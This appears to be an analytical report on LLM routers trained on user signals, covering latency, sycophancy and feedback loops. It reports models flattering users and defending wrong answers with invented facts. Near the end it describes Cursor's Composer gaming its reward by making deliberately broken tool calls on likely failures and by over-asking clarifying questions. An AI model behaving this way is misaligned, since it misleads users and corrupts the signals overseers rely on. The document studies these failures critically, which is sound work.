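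In 324,029 conversations, each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Nearly all of the drop came from the longest waits. Among the fastest 80% of conversations, with typical waits of 10 to 40 seconds, the rate hardly varied. In the slowest tenth, with a typical wait of 111 seconds, it was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth. That gap is about 16% of the average rate, so the invented 12% is plausible for a reasoning model that takes a couple of minutes, if the router counts follow-up questions as successes.

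Votes between the two answers showed no clear effect of waiting. The congestion estimate for the effect of doubling one answer's wait ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, which is consistent with a moderate penalty but not a large reward. A vote records only which answer was better, so it can't show that both were slow. A router trained on preference votes might therefore learn little about users' impatience, and would learn more from whether they continue the conversation.

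Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat. When congestion made a reply take about 2.7 times as long, the chance that the user sent another message fell by 1.8 percentage points, from 39%. The effect was clearest for GPT-3.5, an old model, and for later replies in a conversation. For GPT-4-class models and for first replies, the congestion estimates were too imprecise to show an effect.

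Some people may have stopped because they had got what they needed. Slow answers had no clear effect on whether Compar:IA's visitors came back within a week, which suggests waiting ended some conversations without driving people away from the site.

Speed can even count against an answer. To save money, Compar:IA sometimes replayed a stored answer, which appeared almost at once instead of gradually. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the replayed text incorrect. This mainly concerns stored answers, since answers from both fast and reasoning models normally appear gradually, but it shows that even a complaint about accuracy can be a reaction to how an answer was displayed.

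Experiments in which people can't easily leave may understate their impatience. Tan and colleagues paid participants to finish a set of tasks, which may be why the delay didn't change their behaviour. Of the 140 who noticed the delay, 45% said it made little or no difference, and only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive.

### ChatGPT's router and its withdrawal

ChatGPT is the most prominent case in which a router, slow answers and user behaviour conflicted. The GPT-5 router appears to have increased the use of reasoning in its first days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 10 August 2025 that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced the post on his blog and took the figures as evidence that few people had used the old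 menu to choose a better model.

The figures count users, not requests. If free users each send ten messages a day and the router sends a random 0.7% of messages to a reasoning model, about 7% of those users will reach one on a given day. The router was not the only possible cause of the increase, since paying users could select GPT-5 Thinking themselves and any user could ask the model to think hard. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Altman cited the increase as a reason to raise the limits on reasoning use.

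OpenAI's staff also adjusted the router directly. On 8 August, in another post that Willison reproduced, Altman said the router had broken for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He added that OpenAI was changing "how the decision boundary works" so that users got the right model more often. The amount of reasoning users received in those days therefore depended on more than what the router had learned from them.

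On 17 September, OpenAI wrote that some users found GPT-5 Thinking slower than they would like. In response, it let paying users choose how long the model thinks and made the shorter Standard setting the default, replacing the longer setting Plus users had before.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning from the free plan and from Go, the cheapest subscription. In its release note, OpenAI said this was "to maximize choice", and users could still select Thinking by hand. The Decoder, citing a report in WIRED, gives two further explanations. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of people who used ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, people on these plans preferred the standard chat experience, and that the router might return once the technology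 improved. Neither the release note nor The Decoder's article describes the feedback, which could have been survey answers, ratings or a fall in usage.

If the source is right, OpenAI based a product decision on usage, and that decision sent hard questions to the faster model by default. OpenAI's public explanation also cites what users preferred, not which model gave them more correct answers. For anyone who didn't press the Thinking button, the result resembles the worked example.

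But this is not evidence that the router had learned to give hard questions to the weaker model. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because a router that had learned to avoid slow answers would have given OpenAI less reason to remove it. Perhaps delay affected the router's training signals and the company's measure of success differently. OpenAI named preference rates among the signals, and on Compar:IA the wait barely affected preferences. To show that the router had changed, OpenAI would need to publish how often the router sent hard requests to the reasoning model each month, along with independent grades for the answers.

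Cost is a strong rival explanation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that OpenAI was counting on many free users not to notice which model they got. Reasoning models are expensive to run, and the change affected people who paid nothing or $5 a month, but not Plus or Pro subscribers. This fits cost-cutting well, though it would also fit if free users were less patient. The later removal from Plus and Pro doesn't show which explanation is right, because those subscribers pay a flat fee and their extra reasoning costs OpenAI money too.

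Better fast models are another possible reason for the withdrawal. In November 2025 GPT-5.1 Instant began to use a little reasoning on harder questions, and GPT-5.2 Instant arrived on the day of the withdrawal. As the fast model improves, users lose less when a hard question goes to it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made this argument for sensitive conversations, because GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests. OpenAI didn't make the same argument for hard questions in general in its release note.

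These explanations can all be true at once. Saving money and keeping impatient users both favour the fast model. The main reason to use the stronger model is accuracy, which usage figures measure less well than cost or user retention.

OpenAI has tried to reduce the delay without giving up the reasoning. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while still thinking and add to the answer afterwards. In the worked example, if this cut the share of users who give up from 12% to 5%, Reasoner's score would rise from 0.80 to 0.86 and it would beat Fast again. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* describes a change that made Instant and Thinking more similar in tone. This should also make users' choices between them a slightly better guide to quality, since fewer people will switch because of tone.

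### Who gets the worse answers?

Novices could lose the most, but how much depends on whether the router can tell them apart from experts. Suppose both groups send equal numbers of the same hard requests. Experts notice 60% of errors, novices notice 10%, and 10% of each group give up waiting for Reasoner. The table shows the recorded scores.

| Users | Fast | Reasoner | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
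| Experts | 0.64 | 0.74 | Reasoner |
| Novices | 0.94 | 0.87 | Fast |
| Both groups together | 0.79 | 0.81 | Reasoner |

A router that cannot distinguish the two groups uses Reasoner for everyone, so the novices benefit from the experts' complaints. A router that can distinguish them, perhaps by how they word their requests or by their past behaviour, learns to give the novices Fast. They then get right answers 40% of the time instead of 63%. Personalisation, which is meant to serve each user better, here gives the weaker model to the users least able to notice the difference.

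People who notice errors but rarely complain can look the same in the log as novices who miss them. A user who catches 60% of errors and objects to one in six of those also complains about only 10% of all errors. But this user can respond to the errors they catch by asking again, checking elsewhere or selecting the reasoning model. Weighting can also make up for this user's missing complaints, but it can't help novices who accept a wrong answer and may act on it.

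Manual controls don't solve the problem for novices, because choosing "Think" requires them to recognise that a question is hard. The under-1% figure from before GPT-5 suggests that few free users will choose reasoning on their own, though some may not have needed it. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparable figure since the withdrawal.

### When a fast answer is the better choice

A preference for speed can be reasonable. Suppose a right answer would save someone T minutes of work and Reasoner takes 2 minutes longer than Fast. Reasoner's extra accuracy saves 0.30 × T minutes on average, so waiting for it saves time overall only if T is more than about 7. Someone who would save 5 minutes from a right answer is better off with Fast, even on a hard question. A router trained only on measured correctness would make this person wait for Reasoner anyway, while one trained on user behaviour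 could learn to choose Fast.

This defence depends on users knowing roughly how accurate each model is. If they notice only 30% of errors and judge the models by those, Fast seems to be right 82% of the time and Reasoner 91%. Waiting for Reasoner then seems worth only 0.09 × T minutes, so they will refuse to wait unless a right answer would save them more than 22 minutes. When a right answer would save between 7 and 22 minutes, they will choose Fast even though waiting for Reasoner would save them more time on average.

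An impatient user who picks the fast model may therefore have a sensible preference for speed or a mistaken belief about accuracy, and the operator can't tell which from the log. The operator could find out by telling a random group of users how often each model is right on questions like theirs. If those users still chose the fast model as often as everyone else, the case for sending impatient users to it would be much stronger.

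## Do preference signals steer a router toward sycophantic answers?

Users may prefer the worse of two answers because it is faster, and they may also prefer it because it agrees with them. Someone who asks whether a quarrel was their fault may rate "no" more highly than "partly", whichever is true. The worry that this could distort routing rests on an argument in three steps:

1. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them.
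2. The models a router can choose from differ in how readily they agree.
3. A router trained on preferences therefore learns to pick the more agreeable model.

Nobody seems to have trained a router on preferences and measured how sycophantic its choices became, so the conclusion is inferred from separate evidence on each step.

### Do people prefer agreement?

Users prefer sycophantic answers when they want advice about a personal conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had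 set up either to endorse or to criticise their behaviour.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and those who rated their trust in the AI rated it 6% to 9% higher. They were also more willing to return with similar questions. In the live chats, participants rated the endorsing replies 0.46 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale. These replies also left them 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants often called the endorsing models "objective" or "fair", so people may not realise they are rewarding agreement.

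These experiments compared endorsement with outright criticism, but the models in a router's pool usually differ less than that. Ordinary conversations also contain many claims that deserve agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), therefore separated agreement in general from inappropriate agreement, where the user's claim needed correction or qualification. The researchers used a language model to grade answers in three collections of human choices. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human labellers' verdicts about 92% of the time.

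The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the one it beat. Each margin is the difference between "more" and "less", in percentage points.

| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | Margin for inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
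| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Users slightly prefer answers that agree with them, and much of this preference is justified. The preference is stronger on some topics. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the margin in favour of agreement was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The largest figure may be imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for any group of more than 100 comparisons. When Arena users made false claims but seemed open to disagreement, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

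Arena probably resembles a router's data most closely, because its users judge answers to their own questions. Ratings inside a product show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could leave them with false beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions.

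The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it. A rating given before the user felt regret would count in the model's favour. But the study couldn't show how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. Severe cases were also rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

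### Does training on preferences create sycophancy?

If people strongly preferred flattery, training models on human preferences should make them flatter more. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using three families of small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They measured how often the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

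After learning from example answers but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different sycophantic behaviours arise at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already deferred to a claim in the question, but they largely kept their answers when a user simply objected. Every version with further training gave way to objections more often. That training included example answers as well as preferences, so the result doesn't isolate preferences as the cause.

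Both studies count against the view that preference training creates most sycophancy, and the small changes that Yang and colleagues found fit the small margins in Meta's data. The argument about routers still holds as long as the models differ in how sycophantic they are, whatever the cause, because a router chooses between finished models.

### How much do models differ?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree with a false, contested or unverifiable claim, and sent them to 14 models. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from under 1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares older and newer models from the same companies, averaging the rates for medium-stakes and high-stakes messages.

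| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 28% | GPT-5.2: 5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 3% | Claude 4.6 Sonnet: under 1% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B: 29% | Llama 4 Maverick: 21% |

Newer models did better in every pair, but large gaps remained between companies. More expensive models were not consistently better. The cheaper GPT-5 Mini agreed inappropriately more often than GPT-5.2 (15% against 5%), but Gemini 2.5 Flash did so slightly less often than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures show that models can differ widely, but they don't measure how often today's models flatter their users, because companies have since released newer models and everyday messages are less likely to prompt flattery than the test messages.

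Personal information about the user can widen the gaps between models. When the researchers put a short user profile before the message, GPT-4o Mini's rate rose from about 41% to 62%, while Claude 4.6 Opus's stayed below 1%. Two models may therefore differ more in a product that remembers its users than in a test without memory.

### Fast and reasoning models

For the GPT-5 router, the more sycophantic choice was the fast model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among the improvements in GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a LessWrong post, quotes test scores for sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052, and the reasoning model scored lower than both. A preference for agreement would therefore push the router towards the fast model, as impatience would. But the two GPT-5 models were at most 0.052 apart, much closer to each other than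 either was to GPT-4o.

Reasoning usually reduces sycophancy in other models too, though not always. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions with and without a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer might be B". The table shows how often models that had answered correctly without the suggestion switched to the wrong answer when given it.

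| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more sycophantic when it reasoned. All six models are old, and most reasoned only because the prompt told them to, which differs from switching to a model trained to reason. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, the length of the reasoning was only weakly and inconsistently related to sycophancy.

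Reasoning can also make the remaining sycophancy harder to detect. Feng and colleagues found that models sometimes defended the user's wrong answer with faulty calculations, invented facts or one-sided arguments. A user who already believes that answer has little reason to check a detailed argument for it, so the log may record the user as satisfied.

### Agreement can win without a vote

A router that learns from user behaviour can favour models that agree with users, even if nobody compares two answers. Suppose a user wrongly objects to a correct answer. One model agrees at once, and the user moves on. Another stands by the answer, and the user objects twice more before leaving. A router that counts each objection as a failure and moving on as a success, much as Cursor's does, records one failure and one success for the model that agreed and three failures for the model that stood by the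 correct answer.

Yao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chat models dropped between 10% and 80% of their correct answers when users objected, depending on the model and the wording. In their own tests, when the user named an alternative answer, most models with further training gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. How often this misleads a router depends on how often users object to correct answers, which can't be determined from a log of objections.

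### How a hard choice magnifies a small lean

A router doesn't have to follow preferences in proportion to their strength. In Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons that weren't ties (28.4 / (28.4 + 19.8)). If a router knew only this about two equally expensive models, one of which was always more agreeable, it could send every query to that model.

| How the router uses the votes | Requests sent to the more agreeable model |
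|---|---|
| Ignores them and chooses at random | 50% |
| Chooses in proportion to the votes | 59% |
| Chooses the model with more votes | 100% |

The usual routing objective works like the last row, because it always picks the model with the highest utility, however small the lead.

The 59% overstates the lean towards sycophancy because much of the agreement was deserved. The two answers also usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may have been better in other ways. In comparisons where exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, Arena's users preferred that answer 55% of the time (10.9 / (10.9 + 8.8)). In Community Alignment the figure was 50.4%, which is close to even.

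A 55% preference becomes weaker still when it passes through whole models, which often behave alike. Suppose one model agrees inappropriately with 28% of doubtful claims and another with 5%, close to the rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and that they are otherwise equally good. If the two behave independently, only the first agrees inappropriately in 0.28 × 0.95 = 26.6% of cases, and only the second in 0.72 × 0.05 = 3.6%. The first model's share of the votes is then

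0.5 + (0.553 − 0.5) × (0.266 − 0.036) ≈ 0.512

With about 7,000 votes, this lead of 1.2 points over an even split would be two standard errors, so a large product could detect it. A router that acted on it would send every such request to the first model, and the rate of inappropriate agreement would then be 28%, compared with 16.5% if the router chose at random.

The same arithmetic can also favour the less sycophantic model. If the second model were just enough better in other ways to gain another 2 points of the vote, the router would always choose it and inappropriate agreement would fall to 5%. Since newer models tend to be more capable and less sycophantic, a preference for capable models may often cancel out the preference for agreement. Price can also outweigh it. In the earlier example, the reasoning model had to raise the score by 0.18 to justify its price, and a lead of about a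 point is far too small to do that. Agreement is most likely to decide the choice between models of similar price and quality.

Users' preference for agreeable answers matters more if the router sorts requests by topic. A router can't easily detect whether a user's claim is false, but it can identify a message about a family quarrel. With ties counted as half a win, the more agreeable answer won 54.3% of all Arena comparisons, 61.7% of those involving false moral or personal claims, and 59.8% of those involving contested claims on the same subjects. A topic-based router could therefore send most requests to the most accurate model and still learn to send personal disputes to the most agreeable one.

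### What a router cannot add

A router doesn't change its models' weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, so it can only choose among answers that the models would already give. Let s(x, m) be the probability that model m agrees inappropriately on request x, and let π(m | x) be the probability that the router picks that model. The probability of inappropriate agreement after routing is

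S(x) = Σₘ π(m | x) × s(x, m)

A router's rate of sycophantic answers to a request is a weighted average of the rates of the models in its pool, so it can't exceed the rate of the most sycophantic model. If every model is very unlikely to flatter the user, the router will be too, whatever preference signal it learns from. Training a model has no such limit, because it can produce a version more sycophantic than any earlier one.

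The limit applies to each request, so a router's average rate of sycophancy can still exceed that of every model it chooses from. Suppose half of the requests are about users' writing and half about their plans. Model A agrees inappropriately on 40% of the writing requests and none of the plans, and model B does the reverse, so each averages 20%. A router that learns to send writing to A and plans to B agrees inappropriately on 40% of all requests, twice the rate of either model alone.

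An experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes close to testing such a choice. They generated 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, such as telling users what to value. A reward model then picked the best. Choosing from more answers did not much change the share of disempowering replies, so selection by preference doesn't always strengthen a model's existing tendency. But Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, whereas a router may learn from raw user reactions. All the answers also came from one model, and the grader that labelled them was noisy.

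Replacing users with an automatic grader doesn't necessarily remove the bias toward sycophantic answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model with each set of instructions and with an opposite set. Models trained with the value-based instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposites. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values gave mixed results. Still, an operator who tells a grader to reward supportive answers could give a router the same preference it would have learned from users.

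### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user feedback probably made a model more sycophantic. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Because OpenAI made several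 changes at once, we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed.

This was training, so the ceiling on a router didn't apply. But when OpenAI decided to launch the new version, it was choosing between two finished models, as a router does. It compared the old and new versions in a small A/B test, using measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The users who tried the new version, which was the more sycophantic of the two, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

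OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the following weekend, when it concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It didn't publish the figures, so outsiders can't tell whether users began rating the model poorly or whether public criticism and staff judgement mattered more.

### The demand for GPT-4o's return

When GPT-5 replaced the older models in August 2025, some users wanted GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a "warmth and understanding" that felt human. Within days, Sam Altman announced that GPT-4o would return. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology.

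A router that learned from model switches would count each return to GPT-4o as a preference for it. On the test that *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes, GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as GPT-5's fast model, so this signal would have favoured the more sycophantic model. But some users wanted GPT-4o because they had built their work around it, and others because they suspected that OpenAI was sending their requests to cheaper models. Some may also have wanted its warmth, which isn't the same as sycophancy. And people who campaign for a model are unlikely to be typical users.

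Users' switches to GPT-4o couldn't have taught the GPT-5 router to choose that model if, as OpenAI's description suggests, the router could choose only among GPT-5 models. The switches could still have counted against whichever GPT-5 model the user had just left. If users left the reasoning model more often than the fast one because it seemed colder, the router would have learned to use the fast one, but if they left both equally often, the switches wouldn't have affected its choice.

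A personalised router with GPT-4o in its pool could have learned to send the people most attached to GPT-4o to that model. This would have served some of them well, but others might have been the users with most to lose from constant agreement, and the router couldn't have told the two groups apart from their switches alone. Quartz reports that users petitioned again, unsuccessfully, when OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, and that some called it a best friend or a mirror of themselves.

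## Does a deployed router reinforce its own errors?

A deployed router's choices determine what its next version can learn. An error can last because the router has stopped collecting the evidence that would correct it.

When a router overrates a model, it uses that model more, and the disappointing results bring the estimate down. Underestimates persist because the router uses the model less and so gets fewer results that could correct them.

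### An unlucky start

Suppose a router has long experience of a model that succeeds on 50% of some kind of request. A new model succeeds on 70%, but the router has to discover this by trying it. It gives the new model five requests and from then on always uses the model with the better record. The probability that the new model succeeds on two or fewer of the five is

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 0.16

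The new model's record is then 40% at best, and the router never tries it again. A model that passes the trial can still fall below 50% after a few more failures. If the router keeps the new model when the two are tied, it has about a 23% chance of eventually dropping the better model for good.

A longer trial helps most when the models differ widely. With 20 requests instead of five, the probability of failing the trial falls from 16% to about 2%. If the new model's true rate is 55%, the probability falls only from 41% to 25%.

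*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a similar example and attributes the problem to partial feedback. If the router saw every model's result on every request, it could safely choose the model with the best record so far, because the record of a model that started with bad luck would still improve while the router used another one.

Cursor's router may reinforce its own errors because it uses an expensive model for a category of work only if the model meets a 75% confidence threshold. If a good model misses the threshold by chance, the router stops sending it that work, so its record may never improve. But many developers choose a model by hand, and if Cursor includes their sessions in the training data, those sessions provide some of the missing evidence.

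Users' own experiments may not be enough to correct a router's errors. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which each user makes a few choices between two options, sees everyone's earlier results, and experiments only for personal benefit. For any fixed number of choices per user, there is some probability that the users as a group give up on the better option. Real users don't see everyone's results or calculate the best strategy, so the result shows only that voluntary switching can't be relied on.

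The same paper cites cases where always choosing the model that currently looks best works well. If requests vary enough, each model will look best for some of them, so the router will keep trying all the models even without deliberate exploration. The risk is therefore greatest when one model looks slightly better for a whole category of requests.

### What random routing repairs

The simplest remedy is to choose the model at random for a small share of requests. Suppose a router with two models does this for 2% of requests, so that 1% go at random to the model it currently ranks lower. If the better model starts with two successes in five, it needs five more trials on average before its observed success rate rises above 50%. At 1% of traffic, that takes about 500 requests.

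Once the router has found the better model, it still sends 1% of requests to the worse one, so users get about two fewer right answers per 1,000 requests. A router stuck on the worse model gives 200 fewer right answers per 1,000. With a 23% chance of getting stuck, the average loss is 46 per 1,000.

Testing by random routing takes more requests when a router has many models and sorts requests into many categories. Ten models and 50 categories make 500 combinations to test. Randomly routing 2% of 10,000 requests gives 200 trials, which is less than one per combination.

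A router can use its trials better by focusing on models whose performance is still uncertain. It adds a bonus to each model's success rate that shrinks as trials accumulate, then picks the model with the highest total. In a hypothetical example, the bonus is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of trials. A model with two successes in five trials scores 0.40 + 0.22 = 0.62, which beats the familiar model's 0.50, so the router tries it again. A model with 20 successes in 50 trials scores only 0.40 + 0.07 = 0.47, so the router doesn't choose it.

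Neither method fixes a wrong target. If users accept smooth wrong answers, random routing will only measure more precisely how often they accept them. Random routing also can't recover the views of people who have left. Suppose 60% of users prefer an agreeable model and 40% prefer a franker one, and the router gives everyone the agreeable model. If 2% of the first group and 10% of the second leave each month and nobody joins, the share who prefer the agreeable model will rise to 81% in a year. The log will show much stronger support for the router's choice than it did at the start. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured such an effect for a router.

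### Evidence from systems retrained on their own choices

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products and learn from what people choose, have the same feedback loop. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, describes simulations in which popular items become more popular and unpopular items become even less popular. In simulations from *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), the effects were generally stronger for users in the minority group. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that the loop made users' behaviour more alike, and that the worst-served users were those pushed furthest towards everyone else's choices.

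These results apply to a router only if it counts successes instead of comparing success rates. Suppose model A answers 900 requests and succeeds on 60%, while model B answers 100 and succeeds on 80%. A has 540 successes and B has 80, so a router that counts successes will favour A, and A's lead will grow with use. A router that compares success rates will favour B. OpenRouter's router favours models popular among its users, so it could have this problem if its own choices count towards popularity.

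*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) presents a method meant to break the loop by correcting for the system's earlier choices instead of making random recommendations. For a router, such a correction works only where every model had some chance of answering, a condition called overlap.

Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (*To Model or to Intervene*, 2019) directly tested whether repeated retraining helps or harms. They simulated a million search sessions and compared rankers that learn from logs, corrected with the true propensities, against one that varies its results slightly and learns from users' responses. In some simulations, users never looked past the tenth result, so lower results were like models that a router never uses.

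When the simulated clicks were reliable and users could reach every result, learning from logs worked at least as well as experimenting, unless position bias was very strong. When users stopped at the tenth result, experimenting worked better. But the loop can also correct errors. With the same ten-result limit, the log-based rankers improved substantially if the researchers deployed the latest version every 200,000 sessions, because each new version brought different results into the top ten.

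In the setting with very noisy clicks, users who looked at a result clicked it 40% of the time if it was irrelevant and 60% of the time if it was perfectly relevant. Rankers trained on these click logs mostly ended up worse than the one they were meant to replace, and deploying them partway through training made them even worse instead of improving them. User reactions to chat answers may be about as noisy, since people miss many errors and complain about some good answers.

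The experimenting ranker initially gave worse results than the existing one. It overtook the existing ranker after about 1,000 sessions with ideal users, 2,000 with moderately noisy users, and 21,000 with very noisy users.

*RouterWorld* ran a similar test on model routers. A random rule chose the models in the first of five rounds. After that, each router chose the models for the next round and learned from all the data collected so far. Routers got full marks for picking the fastest model that was correct, and less for a slower correct one. Two simple routers hardly improved, while BaRP, which keeps varying its choices, rose from 0.294 to 0.320. The researchers conclude that diverse data matters more than a large amount of it. But a flat score shows that the extra data didn't help, not that errors grew, and BaRP differs from the other routers in more ways than its experimentation.

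In another experiment, the researchers had a language model choose which model should answer each request, and trained routers on the resulting logs. They tried three set-ups for making the choice: a small Qwen model, Claude, and Claude with retrieved examples to consult. No router scored higher than the set-up that had produced its log, and each copied that set-up's balance between accuracy and speed. This may be partly because most of the routers learned only from logged successes, with the model that had answered labelled as the correct choice. A model that was never chosen could not appear as a correct choice, and the data did not show whether a faster model would also have been right.

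### Tab and Composer: learning from live users

Cursor has used live user behaviour to train two of its coding models, and has described what went wrong. These models don't route requests, but the signals used to train them are much like those used to train Cursor's router.

Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

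0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore gains from a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Its training method requires data from the current version, so Cursor releases a new version and collects reactions to it every 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Tab also gets no feedback when it makes no suggestion. If it wrongly learned to stay silent in some kind of file, it would get little data showing that users would have accepted its suggestions there.

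*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can train a new version of its coding agent, Composer, on user reactions and check it against a set of tests as often as every five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, this training increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and cut waiting time by 10.3%. The quality gains are small and were measured with the same kinds of signal used in training. Shorter waits may also have influenced users' reactions.

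Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a broken command to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so these failures didn't count against it.

This is selection bias that the learner could exploit, because its own behaviour determined which cases were recorded. In an invented example, Composer attempts 50 easy tasks and succeeds on 90%, and 50 hard ones and succeeds on 30%, for an overall success rate of 60%. If it breaks the call on every hard task, only the easy ones remain in the data, and its recorded success rate rises to 90%, but users get a working result on only 45 of the 100 tasks instead of 60.

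Inverse propensity weighting would not have helped, because the discarded cases had no chance of being counted. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. A router could learn similar behaviour without producing any errors itself. If its log omits requests that time out or that users abandon, it will favour the model whose failures are most often omitted.

The other problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and without a correction the number of edits would have fallen sharply. Cursor had to change the reward, because the problem was a wrong target rather than missing data.

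Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities for such tricks, but argue that it also makes them harder to get away with. In a simulation, cheating just raises the score, whereas real users want their work done and will react if it isn't. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition, and each trick helps developers find a problem to fix.

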